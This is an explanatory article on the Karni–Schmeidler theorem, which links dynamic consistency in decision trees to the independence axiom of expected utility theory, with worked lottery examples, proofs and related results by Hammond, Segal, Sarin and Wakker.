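# The Karni–Schmeidler theorem: dynamic consistency and the independence axiom

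## What does the theorem say?

The Karni–Schmeidler theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty. It concerns problems in which an agent plans a series of choices with chance events in between. Given two assumptions about how the agent treats chance events, it will still want to follow its plans later on in every such problem if and only if its preferences obey the independence axiom, the most disputed assumption of expected utility theory. The economists Karni and Schmeidler published the result in 1991 in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* (*Journal of Economic Theory* 54(2), 401–408), following a 1990 working paper.

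### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. In *Behavior under risk*, Epstein follows Frank Knight in using "risk" only for situations where the probabilities are known.

If F and H are lotteries and p is a probability, the mixture pF + (1−p)H is the lottery that gives each outcome p times its probability under F plus (1−p) times its probability under H. For example, mixing "$3,000 for sure" with "nothing for sure" at p = 0.25 gives a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 75% chance of nothing.

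In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preferences over lotteries, which textbooks now usually give as four. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who weakly prefers F to G (likes F at least as much) and G to H also weakly prefers F to H. Continuity means that if the agent strictly prefers F to G and G to H, then it strictly prefers some mixture of F and H to G, and G to some other mixture of F and H, so no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence means that the agent weakly prefers F to G exactly when it weakly prefers pF + (1−p)H to pG + (1−p)H, for every lottery H and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1.

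If an agent's preferences obey all four conditions, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. There is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of u.

That result relies mainly on independence. We can assign the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. Completeness, transitivity and continuity are then enough to find, for any outcome x in between, a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between getting x for sure and getting the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. This measures outcomes only one at a time. Independence lets us replace x with this equivalent lottery wherever x occurs inside a bigger lottery, and the agent will be indifferent to the change. Doing this for every outcome turns a lottery that gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability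 p₂ and so on into one that gives the best outcome with probability p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … and the worst otherwise. This expression is linear in the probabilities, so doubling an outcome's probability doubles its contribution, whatever else the lottery contains.

Without independence, the substitution can fail. An outcome might be worth an 85% chance of the best prize when it stands alone, but only a 75% chance when it is one of several possible outcomes. Preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence are called non-expected-utility preferences. A person with such preferences can still rank any two lotteries, but not by this kind of average.

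### $3,000 or a chance of $4,000

Let F be $3,000 for sure, G an 80% chance of $4,000 (otherwise nothing), and H nothing for sure. Many people prefer F to G, even though G pays $3,200 on average. When the same people choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, many choose the chance of $4,000. The problem comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). Economists call the pattern the common ratio effect because, in both choices, the chance of winning $4,000 is 80% of the chance of winning $3,000.

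Each of the long-odds lotteries is a mixture of F or G with H at p = 0.25:

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $3,000 | Chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25F + 0.75H | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25G + 0.75H | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

Someone who prefers F to G, yet prefers 0.25G + 0.75H to 0.25F + 0.75H, violates independence. Ordinary caution about money can't explain these preferences. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring F to G requires u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). Preferring the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000 requires 0.2 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000), and dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u($4,000) > u($3,000). No function u satisfies both inequalities. A cautious expected utility maximiser, for whom the extra $1,000 hardly matters, takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 25% chance of $3,000 in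 the second.

The same point can be shown on a graph. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, plot lotteries over three prizes as points, with the probability of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best prize on the vertical axis. An expected utility maximiser's indifference curves are then parallel straight lines. F is at (0, 0) and G is at (0.20, 0.80), so the line between them has a slope of four. The mixtures are at (0.75, 0) and (0.80, 0.20), and the line between them has the same slope. If the parallel indifference lines are steeper than this, the agent chooses the $3,000 both times. If they are flatter, it chooses the $4,000 both times, and if their slope is exactly four, it is indifferent both times. The common pattern requires curves that are steeper than four near F and flatter than four near the mixtures.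 Epstein describes a hypothesis by the economist Mark Machina that indifference curves "fan out" across the graph in this way.

### The same problem as a tree

In the example so far, the agent chooses once between two lotteries and waits for the outcome. The theorem becomes relevant when the long-odds choice unfolds in stages.

Suppose the agent starts at a chance node. With probability 75% it gets nothing and the problem ends. With probability 25% it reaches a decision node, where it must choose between F and G. If it chooses F, it gets $3,000. If it chooses G, it reaches another chance node, which gives it $4,000 with probability 80%. A diagram of chance nodes and decision nodes like this is called a decision tree.

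A plan is a set of choices, made at the start of the tree, one for each decision node the agent might reach. This tree has one decision node, so there are only two plans, "take F if I get there" and "take G if I get there". An agent who adopts the F plan holds a compound lottery, which is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. It is written (F, 0.25; H, 0.75), or in general (F, p; H, 1−p).

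Three conditions describe how an agent might behave in such a tree.

Reduction of compound lotteries, or reduction for short, means being indifferent between a compound lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. An agent who satisfies reduction does not care whether a 20% chance of $4,000 comes from one draw or from a 25% draw followed by an 80% draw.

Consequentialism, as decision theorists use the word here, means choosing at a node as if the rest of the tree had never existed. It is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name. The agent who has come through the 25% draw and now faces F or G makes the same choice it would make if offered F or G without any earlier draw. Gul and Lantto express this as the condition that when the same final decision node appears in two different trees, the agent makes the same choice at it in both.

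An agent is dynamically consistent if, at a later node, it prefers the option prescribed there by the plan it judged best at the start. This is hard to test, because an observer who sees the agent take F at the node cannot tell whether it had planned on F all along. To address this, Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, compares the tree with a second version in which the agent must commit itself before any chance event occurs. In the example, the agent would have to commit to F or G before the 25% draw. If it commits to G there but takes F in the original tree, it is dynamically inconsistent.

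Epstein adds that the options in the committed version should be the compound lotteries themselves, not the one-stage lotteries obtained by multiplying the probabilities. Otherwise an agent that merely dislikes two-stage gambles could choose differently in the two versions, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had changed its mind.

F ≽ G means that the agent weakly prefers F to G at the start, and ∼ means indifference. F ≽ₙ G means that the agent weakly prefers F to G at the later decision node. The agent reaches that node with probability p and would otherwise have received H, so this later preference could in principle depend on p and H. Each condition below holds for all lotteries F, G and H and every p above 0 and at most 1.

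| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Reduction | (F, p; H, 1−p) ∼ pF + (1−p)H |
| Consequentialism | F ≽ₙ G exactly when F ≽ G |
| Dynamic consistency | F ≽ₙ G exactly when (F, p; H, 1−p) ≽ (G, p; H, 1−p) |
| Independence | F ≽ G exactly when pF + (1−p)H ≽ pG + (1−p)H |

Unlike the other entries in this table, independence involves no later node or compound lottery, and one can test it on an agent who never makes more than one decision.

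### The statement

Etchart-Vincent restates the theorem for an agent that satisfies reduction and consequentialism and has complete, transitive and continuous preferences. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its preferences satisfy independence.

The $3,000/$4,000 agent shows what happens when independence fails. At the start, by reduction, the plan "take F" amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000 and "take G" to a 20% chance of $4,000. The agent prefers the latter, so it plans to take G. Suppose it then reaches the decision node. By consequentialism, the 75% chance it had of getting nothing no longer affects its choice. It now faces $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000, and it prefers the $3,000. It abandons its plan, although the plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

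The theorem requires dynamic consistency in all trees, so one tree in which the agent's later preference differs from its plan is enough to violate it. Etchart-Vincent draws the corollary that an agent with non-expected-utility preferences who satisfies reduction and consequentialism cannot *universally* be dynamically consistent. Such an agent may still follow its plans in some trees. For example, if the chance of reaching the choice were 99% instead of 25%, the same person might well plan on the $3,000 and then take it.

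Sources differ on whom to credit for the result. Etchart-Vincent presents the statement above as a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond, recast in the more usual formalism of Karni and Schmeidler and of Peter Wakker. Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007), in *Consistent Dynamice Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, credit the equivalence to Karni and Schmeidler. They also report a companion result from 1994 by Oscar Volij, that if dynamic consistency and either reduction or consequentialism hold, the other of those two is equivalent to independence. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, summarise Karni and Schmeidler as showing that reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency can hold together only if expected utility does. This is one half of the equivalence, and the other is that an expected utility maximiser who satisfies reduction and consequentialism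 never has reason to abandon a plan.

The terms also vary between authors. Sarin and Wakker point out that Hammond's "consequentialism" includes both dynamic consistency and the equivalence of differently drawn trees, while the condition called "consequentialism" here appears in Hammond's work as "consistency". Reduction is often left unstated. Gul and Lantto derive expected utility from consistency and consequentialism without listing reduction separately, but their definition of consistency already includes it, because their consistent agent ranks plans by the one-stage lotteries the plans produce. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* also presents Hammond's result with dynamic consistency and consequentialism as its only premises. Readers of a two-premise version should check where it assumes reduction, since giving up reduction is one way to violate independence and stay dynamically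 consistent.

### Why "atemporal"

The theorem concerns plans and later choices in what Etchart-Vincent calls a sequential problem, where the consequence comes only at the end and time is just the order in which events and decisions occur. This is why Karni and Schmeidler's title begins with the word "Atemporal". Etchart-Vincent distinguishes such problems from intertemporal ones, in which decisions produce a stream of consequences, such as a person's consumption over the years, and the date of each consequence matters. Epstein allows that the stages of a sequential problem may take up no real time and exist only in the way the agent looks at the problem.

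This removes the most familiar reason for abandoning a plan, which is impatience. Someone who decides in January to start saving in June, and in June puts it off again, has probably changed course because they could now enjoy spending the money right away. Impatience can't explain a change of plan in the $3,000/$4,000 tree, because the payoff arrives at the end whichever option the agent takes. The only change between the start and the decision node is that the agent has escaped a 75% chance of getting nothing. If the agent now wants something other than what it planned, the reason must be its attitude to risk.

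The restriction also makes reduction easier to accept. Suppose the 25% draw took place in spring and the payout in winter. A person might reasonably want to learn the result early, to decide how much to spend over the summer, and would then care about the staging as well as the final probabilities. When the draw and payout happen within a minute, learning the result early doesn't help with such planning. Epstein says reduction has "considerable normative appeal" in problems that are short or whose stages are only conceptual, but notes that someone who enjoys or dislikes gambling for its own sake might violate it even there.

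## How does the proof work, and which assumptions does it need?

One can reconstruct the proof in a few lines from the conditions as restated by Etchart-Vincent and by Lapied and Toquebeuf, although Karni and Schmeidler may have arranged their own argument differently.

### The chain of equivalences

The proof uses a decision tree in which, with probability p, the agent chooses between lotteries F and G, and otherwise receives lottery H. The lotteries can be any lotteries, and p can be any probability above 0 and at most 1. If the agent satisfies consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction, then each statement below is equivalent to the one before it.

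1. F ≽ G. At the start, the agent weakly prefers F to G.
2. F ≽ₙ G. By consequentialism, it has the same preference at the later node.
3. (F, p; H, 1−p) ≽ (G, p; H, 1−p). By dynamic consistency, its ranking of the plans agrees with that later preference, so it weakly prefers "take F" to "take G".
4. pF + (1−p)H ≽ pG + (1−p)H. By reduction, each plan is exactly as good as its one-stage counterpart, and transitivity carries the preference over.

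So F ≽ G exactly when pF + (1−p)H ≽ pG + (1−p)H, which is the independence axiom.

The converse also uses consequentialism and reduction, but it assumes independence and derives dynamic consistency. By consequentialism, F ≽ₙ G exactly when F ≽ G. By independence, that holds exactly when pF + (1−p)H ≽ pG + (1−p)H, and by reduction exactly when (F, p; H, 1−p) ≽ (G, p; H, 1−p). The agent's preference at the node therefore always matches its plan.

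Neither direction of the proof uses continuity, which is needed only afterwards, to get from independence to expected utility. For example, someone who ranks lotteries by the chance of death, and uses the average payout only to break ties, satisfies independence and can pass every step above. But no utility function represents their preferences, because no amount of money makes up for even the smallest extra chance of death.

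### Finding the step one rejects

*Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles* (Wakker, 1999) turns the chain into a test that people can try on themselves. A box contains one blue card, which is equally likely to carry any number from 1 to 11. The chooser can have $10 million for sure, or $50 million unless the card is number 11. Wakker then changes the problem one step at a time, until the choice is between an 11% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of $50 million.

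| Change to the problem | Condition under which the choice stays the same |
|---|---|
| The card came from a pack of 100 in which the other 89 were red and paid nothing; the chooser has seen that it is blue | Consequentialism |
| The chooser must announce the decision a minute before the draw | Dynamic consistency |
| The diagram shows the decision first and the draw afterwards | Context-independence |
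| The chooser learns the card's colour and number at the same moment | Reduction |

Of 26 people who tried this, mostly econometricians, 18 took the sure $10 million in the original problem and the chance of $50 million in the final one. Anyone who does so must switch at one of the four changes, and that change shows which condition they reject. Wakker cites two experiments from 1998 that tested similar conditions. In both, people violated dynamic consistency more often than the other conditions.

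In the three-condition proof, context-independence is part of dynamic consistency rather than a separate condition. Wakker also used to leave it out of lectures, because the redrawn diagram describes the same situation, but he found that many audience members wanted to switch their choice at that point.

### Other ways to divide the assumptions

The theorem assumes reduction and consequentialism, and shows that dynamic consistency is then equivalent to independence. In *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, Volij (1994) instead assumes dynamic consistency and one of the other two conditions, and shows that the third is equivalent to independence.

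Given dynamic consistency and reduction, the agent's preference between F and G at the later node matches its preference between pF + (1−p)H and pG + (1−p)H. Consequentialism requires the later preference to also match the agent's preference between F and G considered on their own. Both matches hold in every tree only if the agent's preferences satisfy independence.

An agent that satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism also satisfies compound independence: F ≽ G exactly when (F, p; H, 1−p) ≽ (G, p; H, 1−p). Adding reduction gives ordinary independence. Deriving reduction from independence requires another step, because an agent could rank compound lotteries in the same order as their one-stage counterparts and still dislike all of them a little for having two stages. The proof rules this out by replacing F and H with their certainty equivalents, the sure sums that the agent finds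 exactly as good. By compound independence, the compound lottery (F, p; H, 1−p) is as good as a compound lottery that pays those sums with probabilities p and 1−p. By ordinary independence, the mixture pF + (1−p)H is as good as an ordinary lottery that pays the same sums with the same probabilities. The agent is therefore indifferent between the original compound lottery and the mixture, provided it treats a compound lottery whose prizes are sure sums as an ordinary lottery.

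Volij (1993), in *Rationality Without the Reduction Axiom*, describes the independence axiom as compound independence combined with reduction. Some authors use the name "independence" for the compound version alone. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, quotes a formulation of this kind by Paul Samuelson and has to assume reduction separately to show that a common pattern of choices violates the axiom.

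### One agent, three routes

The role of each assumption is easier to see with an exact formula for the $3,000/$4,000 agent. Rank-dependent utility is a family of non-expected-utility models in which the agent converts probabilities into decision weights before averaging. In a simple version, a chance p of winning $x, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)·x dollars, where w(p) = p/(2−p). An 80% chance has a weight of about 0.67, a 25% chance about 0.14, a 20% chance about 0.11, and certainty has a weight of 1.

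Under the formula, the sure $3,000 (F) is worth $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 (G) is worth $2,667. The 25% chance of $3,000 is worth $428.60 and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $444.40, so the ranking reverses, which is the common ratio effect.

So far the formula ranks only one-stage lotteries. As Epstein explains, behaviour in a tree depends on two further rankings, one of the compound lotteries that the agent compares when it makes its plan and one of the options at the later node. Epstein describes three ways to derive them from the ranking of one-stage lotteries, which give these results in the example:

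| | Keeps both reduction and consequentialism | Drops consequentialism | Drops reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan "take F", valued at the start | $428.60 | $428.60 | $428.60 |
| Plan "take G", valued at the start | $444.40 | $444.40 | $381.00 |
| F, valued at the node | $3,000 | $428.60 | $3,000 |
| G, valued at the node | $2,667 | $444.40 | $2,667 |
| What the agent plans | G | G | F |
| What the agent takes | F | G | F |

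An agent that keeps both reduction and consequentialism abandons its plan, as before. By the formula, both plans would be worth $1,000 if the chance of reaching the node were one half. At any higher chance the conflict would disappear, because the agent would plan to take F and then do so.

In Epstein's version of the tree, the agent can also choose a third lottery at the start instead of the first draw. Suppose this third lottery is a sure $435. A naive chooser, who does not foresee its change of mind, enters the tree because it expects to carry out a plan worth $444.40. It then takes F, which was worth only $428.60 when judged from the start. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree, sees that it would take F, and accepts the $435. Epstein notes that such an agent would pay to commit itself. Here it would pay up to about $9, the difference between $444.40 and $435.

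An agent that drops consequentialism can keep to its plan if, at the node, it still values F and G as parts of the whole lottery it faced at the start. Epstein calls this "constant tastes" and credits Machina with its main defence. The agent compares $428.60 with $444.40 both at the start and at the node, so it plans to take G and does so. Gul and Lantto report the general conclusion that, without an added condition such as consequentialism, consistency with a ranking of one-stage lotteries does not restrict that ranking.

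In return, H continues to matter after the agent can no longer receive it. Suppose the 75% branch had paid $3,000 instead of nothing. The F plan would then give $3,000 for sure. The G plan would give a 95% chance of at least $3,000 and a 20% chance of another $1,000. Rank-dependent utility applies w to each chance, which makes the G plan worth about $2,825. The agent would now plan F and take F, although only the prize on the branch that did not occur has changed. The agent therefore can't solve the tree by folding back, which means working from the last decision to the first and valuing each part on its own.

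When the chance of reaching the node is very small, this agent's choices there come close to expected utility. For small p, w(p) is close to p/2, so the agent in effect chooses by average payoff, comparing $3,000 with $3,200 (80% of $4,000). But Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, shows that an agent's preferences at successive nodes can satisfy reduction and dynamic consistency without converging to expected utility.

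The remaining route, from Segal's (1990) *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, drops reduction. The agent replaces each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent, then values the resulting one-stage lottery. F is already a sure $3,000, so the F plan is a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $428.60. G has a certainty equivalent of $2,667, so the G plan is a 25% chance of $2,667, worth $381. The agent therefore plans to take F, and later takes it.

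This method produces dynamic consistency in every such tree. If the agent prefers F to G at the node, F has the higher certainty equivalent, so replacing G with F in a plan raises one prize without changing its probability. Any agent that always prefers a better prize at the same odds will then prefer the new plan. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, add that every continuous ranking of one-stage lotteries that favours better prizes extends to compound lotteries in exactly one way that is also continuous, favours better prizes and satisfies compound independence. Segal's method derives the agent's ranking of plans from its later preferences, and they contrast this with Machina's approach, which does the reverse.

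But the agent now cares how many draws produce a given chance. It values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $444.40 if there is one draw and at $381 if there are two, so it would pay up to about $63 to have the draws combined. If it were offered the one-stage lotteries instead of the tree, it would choose the 20% chance of $4,000, even though it plans F in the tree. Segal reports evidence that people do not always obey reduction but do seem to satisfy compound independence, which supports the method as a description of behaviour. Dekel and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already identified their rule for combining chances as the axiom to relax in any theory that allows for a liking or dislike of gambling.

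### The ice-cream vendor

Segal's method suggests that an agent can fold back and keep non-expected-utility preferences, as long as the agent doesn't multiply probabilities. Sarin and Wakker show that such an agent must give up something more basic than multiplication.

In Sarin and Wakker's example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw this as a tree in three ways: weather first and then crowd, crowd first and then weather, or a single chance node with four branches. The vendor makes no decision between the two events. If the vendor could decide how much to stock after seeing the weather, the order would matter. Sarin and Wakker assume that all three trees lead to the same preferences over the four possible profits, and call this interchangeability. They also assume that the vendor folds back,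 but they allow any model for finding the certainty equivalents.

The rank-dependent formula shows how these assumptions can clash. Suppose warm and cold days are equally likely, big and small crowds are equally likely, and the weather doesn't affect the crowd. The vendor makes $900 on a warm day with a big crowd, nothing on a warm day with a small crowd, and $450 on a cold day whatever the crowd. Since w(0.5) is one third, a 50:50 gamble is worth its lower prize plus a third of the difference between the prizes.

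If the weather comes first, a warm day is worth $300 and a cold day $450, so the business is worth $350. If the crowd comes first, a big crowd is worth $600 and a small one $150, so the business is worth $300. At a single node with four branches, the same formula gives $334. The profits and their probabilities are the same in all three cases.

Sarin and Wakker prove that a vendor who folds back can avoid such differences in general only by satisfying independence. Their proof uses separable events. An event is separable if the vendor's preferences about how profits vary within it do not depend on the profits outside it. Folding back the weather-first tree makes "warm" separable, because the vendor values a warm day without considering the cold-day profits. It makes "cold" separable in the same way. Folding back the crowd-first tree makes "big crowd" and "small crowd" separable. Because the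 trees are interchangeable, all four events are separable in the single-node tree too.

The last step relies on a theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968. "Warm" and "big crowd" overlap, but neither contains the other. Gorman's theorem implies that when two separable events overlap like this, their intersection, their union, and the parts that lie in only one of them are also separable. Applying the theorem to each overlapping pair shows that every event in the example is separable. Separability of every event is the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in problems without known probabilities. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome unless some event occurs, the choice between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is.

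The argument requires only these four combinations of weather and crowd, with profits that can take any value, rather than a large collection of trees. It never multiplies probabilities, and the events need not have known probabilities.

Folding back in one fixed order is not enough to imply independence. A vendor who always puts the weather first could use one valuation rule for warm days, another for cold days and a third to combine the results, then define the value of the single-node tree as the final figure ($350 in the example). The weather-first and single-node trees would agree, but "big crowd" would not have to be separable. The vendor would have to satisfy independence only if they also accepted the crowd-first tree as equivalent.

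Lapied and Toquebeuf use the same distinction to reconcile two later theorems about agents who satisfy consequentialism and dynamic consistency when probabilities are unknown. A 1998 theorem by Sarin and Wakker allows certain departures from expected utility in the last stage of a tree. A 2002 theorem by Paolo Ghirardato allows none at any stage. Sarin and Wakker fix the order of events, while Ghirardato's conditions cover every event and so make the agent indifferent to the order.

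Sarin and Wakker find it "eminently reasonable" to require interchangeability in decision analysis, because whoever draws the tree chooses the order of the nodes arbitrarily. They accept that in a psychology experiment the order in which people hear about events may affect how they see them. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to using Segal's method as a guide to good decisions, but a much weaker one to using it to describe how people behave.

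The result gives independence but not expected utility. It implies that the vendor ranks profits by a sum of four functions, one for each combination of weather and crowd. A dollar might then count for more on a warm day than on a cold one for reasons unrelated to probability. Expected utility requires a single utility function, weighted by the probabilities. Sarin and Wakker list several ways to get from independence to expected utility, including slightly stronger versions of independence. If probabilities are known for all events, it is enough to extend interchangeability to all of them. If the outcomes are themselves lotteries over prizes, it is enough that the agent prefers better outcomes.

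## Does the theorem show that a rational agent must obey independence?

Many economists and philosophers have used this result, or a close relative of it, to defend expected utility as a standard of rationality. The defence runs as follows:

1. A rational agent is dynamically consistent.
2. A rational agent satisfies consequentialism.
3. A rational agent satisfies reduction.
4. An agent that satisfies all three conditions obeys independence.
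5. So a rational agent obeys independence.

The theorem supplies only step 4. The three premises above it are claims about how an agent ought to choose, and they need separate arguments.

### Raiffa's urn

Howard Raiffa gave an informal version of the defence in 1968, more than twenty years before Karni and Schmeidler's article. In his example, which Lotito retells, an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one ball at 9:00. An orange ball wins some prize Q. A white ball lets the agent choose, at 9:05, between $1 million for sure and a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what Q was. He also asks whether an agent that had to announce its choice at 8:55 should announce anything other than what it would choose at 9:05.

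If the answer to both questions is no, the agent must make the same announcement whatever Q is. Suppose Q is $1 million. Announcing "the sure million" guarantees $1 million, while announcing "the lottery" gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If Q is nothing, the first announcement gives an 11% chance of $1 million and the second a 10% chance of $5 million. These are the options in the Allais paradox, a problem from the 1950s in which people most often take the guaranteed million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second. But an agent with those preferences makes different announcements for different values of Q. At 9:05 the agent faces the same two options whatever Q is, so if Q no longer affects its choice, it will go back on one of the announcements.

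Answering no to Raiffa's question about Q amounts to accepting consequentialism, and answering no to the question about timing amounts to accepting dynamic consistency. One also assumes reduction, less noticeably, by multiplying 11/100 by 10/11 to get 10%.

### Hammond's version

In 1988 Peter Hammond turned this line of thought into a theorem with a wider scope. The theorem starts from a decision rule rather than from preferences. The rule names the acceptable options at every decision node of every finite tree. Two premises matter most here. Hammond's "consequentialism" requires that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, even if the trees have different shapes. Hammond's "consistency" requires the rule to recommend the same options at a node as it would if the tree began there. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist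 Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary written by a language model, which Hammond called "very good".

In the $3,000/$4,000 example, one tree starts with the 25% draw and then offers a choice between F and G. Another offers an immediate choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both trees make the same final lotteries available, so by Hammond's consequentialism the agent must end up with the same lottery in each. By consistency, an agent that chooses F over G when offered only those two also chooses F when it reaches that choice in the first tree. It must therefore choose the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second tree, as independence requires.

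This derivation doesn't refer to plans. Lotito points out that, in one of Hammond's senses of consistency, any series of choices carries out some plan, so an agent can't be inconsistent merely by changing its mind. Hammond's premises instead rule out getting different results from two decision trees that offer the same possibilities. Hammond's "consequentialism" therefore assumes both that a plan is exactly as good as its final lottery and that choosing step by step is equivalent to choosing everything at the start. Karni and Schmeidler's formulation separates these two assumptions.

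The philosopher Edward McClennen took Hammond's principle apart further in 1990. Lotito gives the resulting conditions, which one can put informally like this:

| McClennen's condition | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Simple reduction | When one choice up front settles everything, rank plans by their final lotteries |
| Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | Accept the same plans whether it chooses once up front or node by node |
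| Dynamic consistency | Accept at each node what the plans it accepted at the start prescribe there |
| Separability | Choose at each node as if the tree began there |

Karni and Schmeidler call separability "consequentialism". In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tested a similar set of four principles with real money. They found that people violated "timing independence", the principle behind Raiffa's question about 8:55 and 9:05.

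Hammond's theorem also establishes completeness and transitivity, which Karni and Schmeidler's theorem assumes. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, shows that the requirements on dynamic choice that support independence differ from those that support completeness and transitivity. One could therefore accept the case for independence and reject the case for completeness, or the reverse. Following Cubitt, Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, use dynamic consistency, separability and "reduction of sequential choice". They derive all three from a single consequentialist hypothesis, provided it applies to the part of the decision tree still ahead of the agent as well as to the whole tree.

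The case for completeness looks weaker. Under Hammond's rule, at least one option is always acceptable, and several may be. An agent that could not compare two options and picked one arbitrarily would behave just like an agent that found them equally good. In the discussion under Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni objects along these lines that the theorem shows only how one can represent an agent's behaviour, not whether the agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates.

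### What inconsistency costs

People change their plans all the time, so why should a rational agent be dynamically consistent? The usual answer is that inconsistency costs money.

To the nearest cent, the agent with the rank-dependent formula values the F plan at $428.57 at the start and the G plan at $444.44. Suppose it is a naive chooser and already holds the F plan. A dealer offers to exchange this for the G plan for $10, and the agent agrees, since the G plan is worth about $15.87 more to it. If the draw goes against the agent, it has lost $10 and gained nothing. If it reaches the node, it now prefers F and pays another $10 to switch back (the dealer could have charged up to about $333), so it has spent $20 to get what it already had. In both cases, the agent would have been better off ignoring the dealer.

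Decision theorists call this a money pump. It is a weak one, because the tree soon ends and the dealer can't start again with the same draw. It also works only on an agent that doesn't foresee the second exchange.

Unlike a naive chooser, a sophisticated chooser foresees when they would abandon a plan. The distinction goes back to Robert Strotz's 1956 work on consumption plans, and Hammond illustrated it in 1976 with a "potential addict", a case without any chance events. This person would most like to try a drug and stop before it does harm, and would rather abstain than become an addict. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser tries the drug, planning to stop, and becomes an addict, whereas a sophisticated chooser realises that they would not carry out that plan and abstains.

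In the $3,000/$4,000 tree, the sophisticated chooser knows that it would take F at the node. It therefore refuses to pay the dealer for a G plan it would not carry out, and settles for the F plan. But it would still pay up to about $15.87 for a device that bound it to G.

Suppose the device costs $10. The agent buys it and ends up with the G plan minus $10. If it had skipped the device and taken G at the node, it would have been $10 richer however the draws came out, so its strategy is dominated. It buys the device anyway because it can't rely on itself to take G at the node.

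The agent will also pay to avoid information. If it can choose between F and G either before or after hearing the result of the 25% draw, it will pay up to $15.87 to choose before. An expected utility maximiser would never pay to stay ignorant in this way. Lotito reports that Machina counted this aversion to free information against sophisticated choice. Karni and Zvi Safra interpreted it more sympathetically, as the agent at the start protecting itself against the agent at the later node.

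Karni and Safra built a general model on this idea and named it "behavioral consistency". They represent the decision maker as a collection of agents, one at each decision node, who play a game. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can from its own node onwards, given what the later agents will do. The model keeps consequentialism and reduction, and Karni and Safra applied it to ascending-bid auctions and to decisions about when to stop a process. But in 1990 Valentino Dardanoni showed that it can select dominated strategies even in very simple trees. In one example, naive choice leads to an outcome that is better for some of the agents and worse for none.

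Authors disagree about whether a sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent. Etchart-Vincent says no, because the agent does not carry out the plan it ranks highest. Lotito says yes, because the agent carries out the plan it adopts, and holds that it violates reduction instead. The money pump supports only consistency in Lotito's sense, since it gives an agent a reason to adopt only plans it will carry out, which a sophisticated chooser already does. The theorem needs the stronger requirement that the agent still prefer, at each node, what the plan it ranks highest prescribes. The arguments from the price of commitment and from dominated strategies must support that requirement.

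Even those costs arise because the agent keeps both consequentialism and reduction. An agent with constant tastes would pay the dealer $10 for the G plan and then stick to it, and an agent using Segal's method would never want to leave the F plan. So the costs are a reason to give up consequentialism, give up reduction, or change one's preferences between lotteries.

### Lost branches and disappointment

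The argument for consequentialism is simple. At the decision node, the agent can have $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. It would have received nothing if the draw had gone the other way, but no choice it makes now can affect that branch or gain it anything from there. Someone offered the same options without a prior draw would face identical prospects, and it is hard to see what reason one of them would have that the other lacks. In practice, people may well disregard the earlier draw. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) varied the history leading up to a decision and found no evidence that it made a difference.

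The past can still matter if it changes what the outcomes are like. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 may be worse than getting nothing in a long-odds gamble. Hammond's framework allows for this because, according to Grilo's summary, the description of the consequences must cover anything that ought to affect the decision, including regret and sunk costs.

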